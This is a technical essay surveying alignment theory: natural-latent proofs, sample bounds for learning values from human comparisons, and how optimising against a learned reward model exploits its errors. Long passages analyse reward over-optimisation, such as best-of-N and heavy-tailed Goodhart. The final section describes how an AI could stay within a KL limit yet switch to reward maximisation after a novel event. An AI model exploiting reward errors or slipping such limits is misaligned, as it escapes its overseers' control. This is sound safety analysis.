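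To extend this from tiny errors to all errors, the proof replaced Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by exactly p, so any counterexample with large errors can be turned into one with tiny errors. It therefore seemed enough to rule out counterexamples with tiny errors.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw while studying the proof for a project with the research group Dovetail. The approximation requires the ratio between P's and Q's probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling makes both probabilities small but doesn't change their ratio. For instance, if P gives a rare outcome a million times the probability that Q does, the KL divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, no matter how rare the outcome is.

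They also had a counterexample to the 9ε claim, in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. A simple case shows how this can happen. Let X₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X₁ = 1, then X₂ = a and Λ is a fair coin flip. If X₁ = 0, then Λ = 0, and X₂ = b except for a one-in-a-million chance of a. The redundancy errors are zero and 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits. Now redraw Λ from X₂. When X₁ = 0 and X₂ = a, the new latent is 1 half the time, although someone who knew only that X₁ = 0 would have given that a probability of one in two million. KL divergence penalises such surprises by the logarithm of their rarity, and the error rises to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ bits, 10.2 times as much. With a chance of one in 10¹² in place of one in a million, the factor is about 20. (The claim assumed that no outcome has probability exactly zero, but replacing the zeros with tiny enough probabilities barely changes these numbers.)

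Harwood and Gillen recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that Lorell helped them strengthen their examples until the growth was unbounded, so no constant can repair the resampling step as long as KL divergence measures the error. Before publishing, Wentworth and Lorell had run a numerical search that suggested a worst case of about 8ε, below 9ε. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they admitted that they had seen similar counterexamples and had taken them for rounding errors. For a while they thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

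### The repair with Jensen–Shannon divergence

In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling step that measures every error by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The square root of this divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so the three-step argument needs no approximation.

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors in the two redundancy conditions, and draw the new latent from the distribution of Λ given X₁. This makes the first error zero. To bound the second, start from the joint distribution with the new latent, in which Λ depends only on X₁. The distribution in which Λ depends only on X₂ is at most √ε₁ + √ε₂ away, because both lie close to the original. Redrawing the latent a second time, now from X₂, leads to a distribution at most another √ε₁ away. The new error is the square of the total distance, so it is at most

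(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The mediation error has the same bound, with ε_med in place of ε₂. If all the errors equal ε, the bound is (3√ε)² = 9ε, which is the same factor of 9 as before, now with a valid proof. For example, if each error is 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.09 bits.

Since Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 1/9 bit (about 0.077 nats). It is also weak for large concepts, as described above, because a Jensen–Shannon error of 0.005 bits can hide 10,000 bits of shared information. The bound repaired only the resampling step, and the conjecture in its original units remained open.

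### The 2026 proof

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, settled the conjecture in August. The theorem covers any two variables X₁ and X₂ with finitely many possible values, and it doesn't need every outcome to have positive probability. There is always a deterministic function Γ of the two variables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ].

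The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors, and the right side is C times the sum of the stochastic errors, all in the usual information units. C is 1,771 regardless of how many values the variables can take.

Lorell spent about a month producing the proof with AI models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A commenter who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. The proof has given people little insight so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose and still hopes for a constructive proof, which would show how to find Γ.

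Other contributors, also using AI models, soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96. C can't go below 1.948. To see how C affects the guarantee, suppose the three stochastic errors of Alice's concept and the mediation error of Bob's latent are each at most ε. The deterministic errors then total at most 3Cε. Together with the natural latent theorem, this implies that someone who knows Bob's latent has at most (1 + 3C)ε bits of uncertainty about Γ, the noise-free version of Alice's concept.

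| Constant C | Uncertainty about Γ | Largest ε that keeps it within 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 (original proof) | 5,314 ε | 0.00002 bits |
| 698 | 2,095 ε | 0.00005 bits |
| 96 | 289 ε | 0.0003 bits |
| 1.948 (lowest possible) | 6.8 ε | 0.015 bits |

*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives the benchmark for judging when the theorem's bound is vacuous. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), since it explains nothing and is trivial to read off. A latent that copies X₁ has a total error of H(X₁|X₂), and one that copies X₂ has H(X₂|X₁). There is therefore always a deterministic latent whose total error is no larger than the smallest of these three.

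By this standard, the bound is vacuous for the two batches of 1,000 coin flips. The coin's bias has zero mediation error and redundancy errors of about half a bit each, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant has a total error of only 3.9 bits, the amount of information the batches share. Accepting some mediation error to reduce the redundancy errors, as the Gaussian formulas allow, lowers the stochastic total to about 0.62 bits and the guarantee to 60 bits, which is still vacuous.

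The theorem is more useful when the shared concept is large and nearly exact. A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post described two 2k-bit strings whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The first half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three trivial latents has an error of k bits. If k is 1,000 and a little noise raises the lowest total error of any stochastic latent to 0.1 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 9.6 bits, while the trivial ones have errors of about 1,000 bits.

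The true constant is probably close to 2. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically over pairs of variables with two or three values each and never found a ratio above about 1.82, and they came close to proving that figure for two fair bits. The later lower bound of 1.948 shows that these small cases understate the worst case, though by much less than in the search that misled Wentworth and Lorell.

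The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. One commenter on *Redux* asked for a Γ that explains the dependence between the views at least as well as Λ does, with redundancy errors at most a constant times larger. Claude Opus 5, an AI model used by another commenter, refuted this with a counterexample. The two views are a fair bit and a copy that is flipped 11% of the time, which share about half a bit of information. Λ reveals the first bit one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank, so it explains a thousandth of the dependence, and its redundancy errors total 0.0005 bits. A constant doesn't qualify as Γ because it explains slightly less than Λ, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least half a bit, a thousand times as much. Making Λ blank more often raises this ratio without limit. Bounding only the sum avoids the problem because Γ can then be a constant,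 even though it explains slightly less than Λ.

A contributor has since extended the theorem to any number of observables, again with a proof in Lean. The bound in that version depends on the number of variables.

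## How much human feedback does a guarantee about learned values need?

An AI can share people's concept of an honest answer and still disagree with them about how much honesty is worth, so an AI that acts on people's values has to learn them from evidence. For language models, the evidence is usually comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, a function that scores answers, to many such choices and then trains the AI to score well. Several theorems give the number of comparisons that is enough to make the result probably close to the best.

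### From choices to rewards

Nearly all of these theorems use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Each answer a has a true reward r(a), and a person prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. The better answer wins 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 99.3% when they differ by 5, and 99.995% when they differ by 10.

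Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer before its output. The learner picks the k weights that make the observed choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after m comparisons is at most

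C × κ × (1/γ) × √((k + ln(1/δ))/m).

Here C is an unspecified constant, κ measures coverage, and 1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). The reward range R is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers.

The square root comes from random variation in which answers win. If every answer won exactly as often as its reward predicts, the likelihood would peak at the true weights and its slope there would be zero. In a finite sample, the win rates differ slightly from those predictions, so the slope is generally not zero. Each of the k directions contributes about 1/m to the square of the slope's size, so the size is about √(k/m).

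The factor 1/γ converts this tilt into an error in the weights. The peak moves by roughly the tilt divided by the curvature of the likelihood, and a comparison with gap z contributes a curvature of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). That is ¼ when the answers are equally good, but falls to about e^(−z) when one is much better. If one answer nearly always wins, the results look almost the same whether the gap is 9 or 10. The proof assumes the worst gap, R, for every comparison. (The lemma as printed has half the range in the exponent, but its proof uses the full range, which is correct because two answers can lie at opposite ends.)

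The coverage factor κ converts the error in the weights into regret. Comparisons reveal a feature's weight only if the compared answers differ in that feature. Suppose the best policy's answers are one unit more polite than a typical answer, while the answers in the data usually differ in politeness by only 0.1. Then κ is 10, and the same guarantee needs 100 times as many comparisons. If no two compared answers differ in politeness, κ is infinite. Even when the differences are spread evenly over all k features, κ can reach about √k, and the bound on regret then shrinks like k/√m.

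The bound applies to a cautious learner, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. A learner that simply maximises the fitted reward can do much worse. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which this second learner's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every m above 1. They also prove a lower bound of order κ√(k/m) for every method, so that part of the upper bound can be improved only by a constant factor. Their lower bound does not contain 1/γ, so it remains open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

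### How many comparisons the bound requires

Zhu and colleagues never give C a value, but the steps of their proof have known constants. Filling them in, for data that vary in all k directions, gives

regret ≤ (2κ/γ) × √((k + 2√(kt) + 2t)/m), with t = ln(1/δ).

In a small case with 10 features, a reward range of 2, good coverage (κ = 1) and 99% confidence, bringing the regret bound down to 0.2, a tenth of the range, takes about 300,000 comparisons. With fewer than about 3,000, the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible regret, and is vacuous.

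With 4,000 features and a range of 10, the same relative accuracy takes 8.3 trillion comparisons, and the bound is vacuous below 83 billion. The table gives the number of comparisons needed for a regret of a tenth of the range.

| Reward range | Best answer beats worst | 10 features | 4,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 340,000 | 44 million |
| 2 | 88% | 300,000 | 39 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 12 million | 1.5 billion |
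| 10 | 99.995% | 64 billion | 8.3 trillion |

Adding features raises the requirement much less than widening the range does. Going from 10 features to 4,000 multiplies it by 130, while going from a range of 2 to a range of 10 multiplies it by more than 200,000. This sensitivity to the range is also why the lemma's misprint matters, since putting half the range in the exponent would reduce the requirement from 8.3 trillion to 390 million.

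Real preference datasets are large enough only for the small case. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained reward models on 80,000 comparisons and tested them against models trained on a mixture of about 700,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons, many of them judged by language models guided by people. The large case needs 200,000 times as many comparisons as *Skywork-Reward-V2* assembled, and its bound is vacuous with fewer than 2,000 times as many. The Skywork models still rank answers well on benchmarks, so their actual errors are probably far below what the bound allows.

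Some papers avoid the problem by assuming a small range of rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which reduces the exponential factor to a small constant, 2e. But with a range of 1, no answer can beat another more than 73% of the time, and a correct answer to an arithmetic question should beat a wrong one nearly always. Dividing all the rewards by 10 to shrink the range doesn't help, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward. The range also grows when people compare whole sequences of actions. In Zhu and colleagues' version for sequences, R is the range of the total reward, so ten steps with a range of 1 each give R = 10.

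### Avoiding the exponential factor

Part of the exponential is an artefact of the proof, which assumes every comparison has the largest possible noise. A comparison that one answer nearly always wins has very little noise. Zhu and colleagues' large-sample theorem accounts for this, so the number of comparisons grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ². In the large case this gives about 380 million comparisons. However, the theorem describes the limit of infinite data and gives no minimum m for it to apply.

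The remaining factor is real when the data contain only lopsided comparisons. With a gap of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 11, about once in 60,000, so telling the two gaps apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Comparing answers of similar quality avoids this problem.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on this idea for online RLHF, where people label new answers during training. Some earlier methods compare the current policy's answers with the original model's. As the policy improves, it wins almost every time, so the labels stop being informative. The new algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R rounds and uses each round's final policy as the opponent in the next. Even against a weak opponent, a round can find a policy that is better by a constant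 amount of reward. Once no answer beats the opponent by more than 1 unit, a lemma limits the shortfall in reward to 20R times the shortfall in win probability.

The number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε is then of order

k × R⁷ × ln(h/δ)/ε²,

where h is the number of candidate reward functions. This settled an open question, since earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential was unavoidable. In numbers, the gain is less clear. R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) for ranges above about 7, but smaller than e^R only above about 22. In the large case kR⁷/ε² is 40 billion before the omitted constant and the logarithm, and ln h itself grows roughly in proportion to k. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in the k features.

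Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, against 73.0% for an older exploration method and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. The practical gain was much smaller than the difference between the theoretical guarantees.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead measures regret in win probability, as several recent papers do. This regret is easier to bound, but the guarantee is weaker. Against a poor opponent, answers that win 99% and 99.99% of the time differ by about one percentage point in win probability but by 4.6 units in reward. The regret bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) still contains an exponential factor, e^(2η), where η controls how strongly training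 optimises the policy.

In September 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, removed the exponential from the leading term without assuming linear rewards. Their algorithm pairs its best guess with a challenger that could plausibly be better. When both answers are close to the best, the gap between them is small and the comparison is informative. For linear rewards, the total regret over m comparisons is of order

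k√(Bm) + k²B²/γ²,

where B is half the reward range. The second term covers the rounds in which the estimates are still badly wrong, and it hardly grows with m, so the average regret per comparison still goes to zero.

In the large case, the second term is about 2 × 10¹⁷. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret stays above the highest possible regret until m reaches about 10¹⁶. This bound therefore remains vacuous for longer than Zhu and colleagues' bound, even though it has a better rate. The algorithm also has to solve a hard optimisation problem exactly in every round.

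### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what people do, without asking them to compare anything. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to estimate the whole feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set is within ε of one in the true set.

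Suppose the environment has S states and A actions, the task lasts T steps, and the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. If the environment's rules don't change over time, any method needs on average at least

(1/512) × (T²SA/ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples in the worst case. A simple method that samples every state and action equally needs at most

8 × (T²SA/ε²) × (ln(SA/δ) + (S − 1)L),

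where L is a logarithmic factor. The two match apart from constants and logarithms, but these are large. For a 5-by-5 grid with four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 57,000 samples and the upper bound about 10.7 billion.

Both figures assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so they count only the samples needed to learn where actions lead, not human effort. When the learner has only recorded demonstrations, coverage matters again. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports a bound of order T⁴S²C*/ε² in this setting, where C* measures how well the recordings cover the relevant situations. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove nearly matching lower bounds for learning from recordings and show that the learned rewards carry over to sufficiently similar environments.

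Zhu and colleagues also derive a much worse bound for an expert who picks whole sequences of actions, with probabilities that rise exponentially with total reward. The number of demonstrations in this bound grows with the square of the number of possible sequences. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about 10¹² sequences, and the square of that is about 10²⁴. They expect that a better analysis would give a smaller bound.

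### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

Metelli and colleagues' guarantee concerns the feasible set, and the true reward is only one member of it. For example, an expert might face a single decision between two actions and always choose the first. The true rewards might be 1 and −1, but rewards of −1 and −1 are also consistent with the choice, because an indifferent expert may always choose the first action. An AI that adopted these rewards could choose the second action and incur a regret of 2, the maximum possible. So even if the feasible set is known perfectly, the bound on the regret of an AI that picks an arbitrary reward from it is vacuous.

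The set of possible rewards is even wider in larger problems. As Metelli and colleagues describe it, the set includes rewards that assign any penalty, or none, to actions the expert never takes, and rewards that move value between earlier and later states without changing which action is best. An AI that stays in the expert's environment can avoid the ambiguity by copying the expert, but in a new environment it needs to know which reward is the true one.

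Excluding some candidate rewards in advance can make the estimate unstable. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, rewards may depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and to a bad state otherwise, while the other actions give even odds. If a small sampling error makes the good state seem slightly less likely than the bad one, the learner infers that the expert prefers the bad state. The feasible set then changes by at least 1, half the full range of rewards, however small the error. More data eventually corrects this, but the amount needed depends on how close the odds are to even, so no single sample size is enough for all cases.

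Data from other environments can remove some of the ambiguity. A driver who slows down only where there are speed cameras has different values from one who slows down everywhere, but we can tell them apart only on roads without cameras. Earlier work showed that demonstrations under sufficiently different conditions make transfer possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) added a method for choosing the most informative conditions. Its sample bound covers transfer to any new dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

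### When the model of human choice is wrong

Comparisons avoid much of this ambiguity because how often people choose the lower-reward option indicates the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. But this works only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Zhu and colleagues' proof shows what happens otherwise. Let b be the largest difference between a person's actual choice probability and the one that the model derives from the true rewards. This bias tilts the likelihood just as chance does, except that it doesn't average out. If the learner widens its margin of caution to match, the bound becomes

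regret ≤ (2κ/γ) × [√((k + 2√(kt) + 2t)/m) + 2b].

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks with m. In the small case, a bias b of half a percentage point uses up the entire allowed regret of 0.2, even with infinite data. In the large case, the bound is vacuous once b exceeds about 0.01 percentage points, and no one could expect a model of human choice to be nearly that accurate.

Careless raters alone can cause a real error of this kind. Suppose people press the wrong button 1% of the time and every comparison is against the same answer, worth 0. An answer worth 5 then wins 98.3% of the time, and one worth 10 wins 99.0%. A learner that ignores the slips eventually estimates the two answers' values as 4.1 and 4.6. It will therefore choose a certain 5 over a 60% chance of 10 and lose 1 unit on average, no matter how many comparisons it has seen.

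Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen with rare choices. Someone who picks an option once in 10,000 times behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it once in 100 million times, but their reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model differ by 9.2. Hong et al. also identify assumptions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model helps. The bound above has this form for a fixed reward range, but its multiplier grows exponentially with the range.

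The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming the wrong bias harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes the person considered both rewards infers that the nearby one is nearly as good or better. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ask how far a demonstrator can depart from standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward is wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even mild departures can cause very large errors.

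The Bradley–Terry model fails when people with different values are pooled, even if each person follows it exactly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that enough comparisons recover one person's rewards up to a constant, but that this fails for a mixture of unlabelled users. For example, suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and 30% prefer B by 10. A wins 51.2% of all comparisons, so a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks A first, although the average user is 2.3 units better off with B. More comparisons would only strengthen the evidence for ranking A first. Identifying the two groups would require several comparisons from each user, and some users supply only one.

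*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a fixed limit on the total amount by which raters depart from the true preferences. Its upper and lower bounds on regret depend on that limit in the same way, so a better algorithm could not remove the dependence.

The reward function can be misspecified too. Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues' bound for curved reward functions includes a term, proportional to the curvature divided by γ, that stays the same as m grows. If the range is 10 and the weights have length at most 1, the curvature would have to be below about 1/22,000 to keep that term under 1. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a bound for such functions can shrink to zero as the data grow.

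## What does optimisation do to a small error in the learned values?

Zhu and colleagues' bound holds only for a learner that is cautious about uncertain rewards. A simpler procedure is to fit a reward model, check that its average error on new answers is small, and then search for the highest-scoring answer. The average error is a poor predictor of how good that answer will be, because a search for high scores also finds answers that the model overrates.

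### One overrated answer in a million

Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways.

| Answer | How often the original model gives it | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | just under 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model's average error on the original model's answers is about one in a million, and a test on 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding no error. But the harmful answer has the highest score, so a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer has a regret of 1, the maximum possible.

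As in Zhu and colleagues' bound, the factor that links error to regret is coverage. Let π₀ be the original policy and π a new one. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π gives. It is 1 for the original policy, 10 for a policy that always gives the good answer, and a million for one that always gives the harmful answer. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original model's answers, which is 0.0011 here. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

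average error on π's answers ≤ ε√C(π).

This comes to 0.0035 for the good answer and 1.1 for the harmful one, which is exactly the error in its score.

A policy that maximises the score can be worse than the best policy only if the model scores the best policy too low or the chosen one too high. Its regret is therefore at most ε√C(best) + ε√C(chosen). The first term may be small, since good answers are often fairly common. The second term depends on which policy the search chooses, and here it is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

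More feedback reduces ε, but how much that helps depends on how rare the original model's answers can be. If the model gives every answer with probability at least p, no score can be off by more than ε/√p, so the regret is at most 2ε/√p. For a fixed p, this bound goes to zero as ε does. But at any given ε, an answer with probability below about ε² can have a completely wrong score, and language models have many answers that rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The bound stays vacuous until ε falls below about 10⁻²³⁵.

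A better learning method cannot remove the dependence on coverage. Suppose one answer has a known reward of ½, and another, which the original model gives with probability 1/C, has a score of ½. The second answer's true reward could be ε√C higher or lower than its score, since either would produce a root-mean-square error of ε. A learner loses ε√C if it avoids this answer when the reward is higher, or gives it when the reward is lower. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove more generally that for any method and any achievable C of at least 16, some problem forces a regret of at least ¼ε√C.

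### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling optimises against a reward model without any training. It draws N answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. Here N is the number of answers, not agents. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N drawn, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the original model. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the average error is at most ε√N.

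| N | Chance of the harmful answer | Regret | Bound on the average error, ε√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.63 | 1.1 (vacuous) |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 3.5 (vacuous) |

Regret falls at first, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, and then rises to its maximum. In the middle rows the bound is far above the true regret, but it becomes vacuous roughly when the true regret becomes serious.

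Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N has a regret of at most order

C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N

for rewards between 0 and 1, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the omitted constants, the best choice of N is about 440 and the bound is 0.31. By N = 10,000 it is vacuous. The bound is much better if matching that policy never requires raising any answer's probability more than tenfold. The first term then shrinks exponentially, and 46 samples bring the total down to 0.08.

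The growth with √N does occur in the worst case. If answers with a combined probability of 1/N are each overrated by ε√N, the root-mean-square error is again ε. If this gives them the highest scores, best-of-N returns one of them 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues also show that even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have a regret of order ε^(2/3) in cases where a better method achieves order ε.

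Experiments have produced the same pattern as the table. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N first rose and then fell as N grew, while the score kept rising. In earlier work, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against small reward models and tracked a separate "real" reward, which rose and then fell roughly as a quadratic in the amount of optimisation.

### Quantilisers

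One response is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person would plausibly take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

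The bound takes two lines to derive. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so picking from it multiplies the trusted probability of each action in it by 1/q and never chooses the rest. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm from action a, then

expected harm = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a)c(a),

which is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Suppose a trusted action is disastrous with probability 10⁻⁶.

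| Fraction q | Bound on the probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 1 (vacuous) |

The bound contains no ε. It holds however wrong the scores are, because it allows for every disastrous action being in the top fraction. In the example with three answers, the harmful answer is in the top fraction, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives it once in 100,000 times and the good answer otherwise. Its regret is about a tenth of the lowest that best-of-N can reach. But q = 0.1 works so well only because 10% of the original answers are good. With q = 0.2, half the quantiliser's answers would be ordinary and the regret would be 0.25.

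According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy puts much more weight on an action than the trusted distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. A maximiser with a penalty for unusual actions has the same problem, because it still tends to settle on a single action.

The guarantee depends on two things that are hard to establish. Someone has to know the trusted distribution's harm rate, and confirming a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million trusted actions without a disaster. Hidden effects must also be harmful or neutral. Otherwise, one action in a thousand might do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm while another does 1,000 units of unnoticed good. The trusted distribution's average hidden effect is then zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could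 choose only the harmful action. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

I expect choosing q to be the harder problem in practice. A fraction of 0.001 gives performance that people manage once in a thousand attempts, which is valuable but well short of what a highly capable AI could do. Each further tenfold reduction in q makes the bound ten times looser.

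### What a limit on KL divergence allows

RLHF usually relies on a softer limit. Training maximises the score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original policy. A related measure, the chi-squared divergence, equals C(π) − 1.

The table shows how likely the harmful answer can become under each limit when that limit is just loose enough to permit a policy that always gives the good answer.

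| What is limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in any answer's probability | 10 times | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% |

KL divergence is so permissive because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Raising a probability from one in a million to 20% multiplies it by 200,000, but the natural logarithm of 200,000 is only about 12.

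A maximiser uses this freedom only when the harmful answer scores high enough to justify the divergence. A score of 1.1 is too low, but with a score of 10, maximising the score within the KL limit would produce the harmful answer about 20% of the time.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores that can be wrong by any amount. It treats the score as the true reward plus an error, and considers how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

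When scores are heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. This policy gives answers that score above t a total probability of c/t. That raises the average by about c or more, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)), where P is the probability under the base policy, and goes to zero as t grows.

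For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Making one in 100,000 answers have an error above a million raises the average score by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the original distribution. If the error instead exceeded t with probability e^(−t), raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

The new policy differs from the original in only one answer in 100,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true reward barely changes, so training has achieved almost nothing despite the very high score. The outcome is worse if there is no limit to the harm those rare answers can do.

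Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose only mediocre answers have errors, and these errors are light-tailed and average zero. An extremely high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent one, so selecting for extreme scores yields mediocre answers.

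Kwa and colleagues' tests on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found an answer that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models still led to over-optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true rewards are not independent.

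Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. Financial returns, for example, really are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

In RLHF, the original model usually predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI can stay close to such a model without staying close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence from people to the model is only 0.001 nats. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

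The gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could explain the human data, halving the initial weight for each extra bit of length. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event E, such as the first email to a particular office, and then maximises the AI's reward. If the variant is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Until E happens, both programs predict the data equally well, so no amount of data changes this ratio.

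The imitator therefore gives the switch to reward maximisation a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) once E occurs. For an AI that is certain to switch, this adds at most about Δ bits to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it then acts. If Δ is 30 bits (about 21 nats), any KL limit above 21 nats permits near-maximal reward, even by means that no person would use. More data helps only because simple events occur in it and are then no longer new, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

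A chi-squared limit is much stricter about this kind of switch. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of exactly 2⁻³⁰, a chi-squared limit of 100 caps its probability under the optimised policy at 0.03%.

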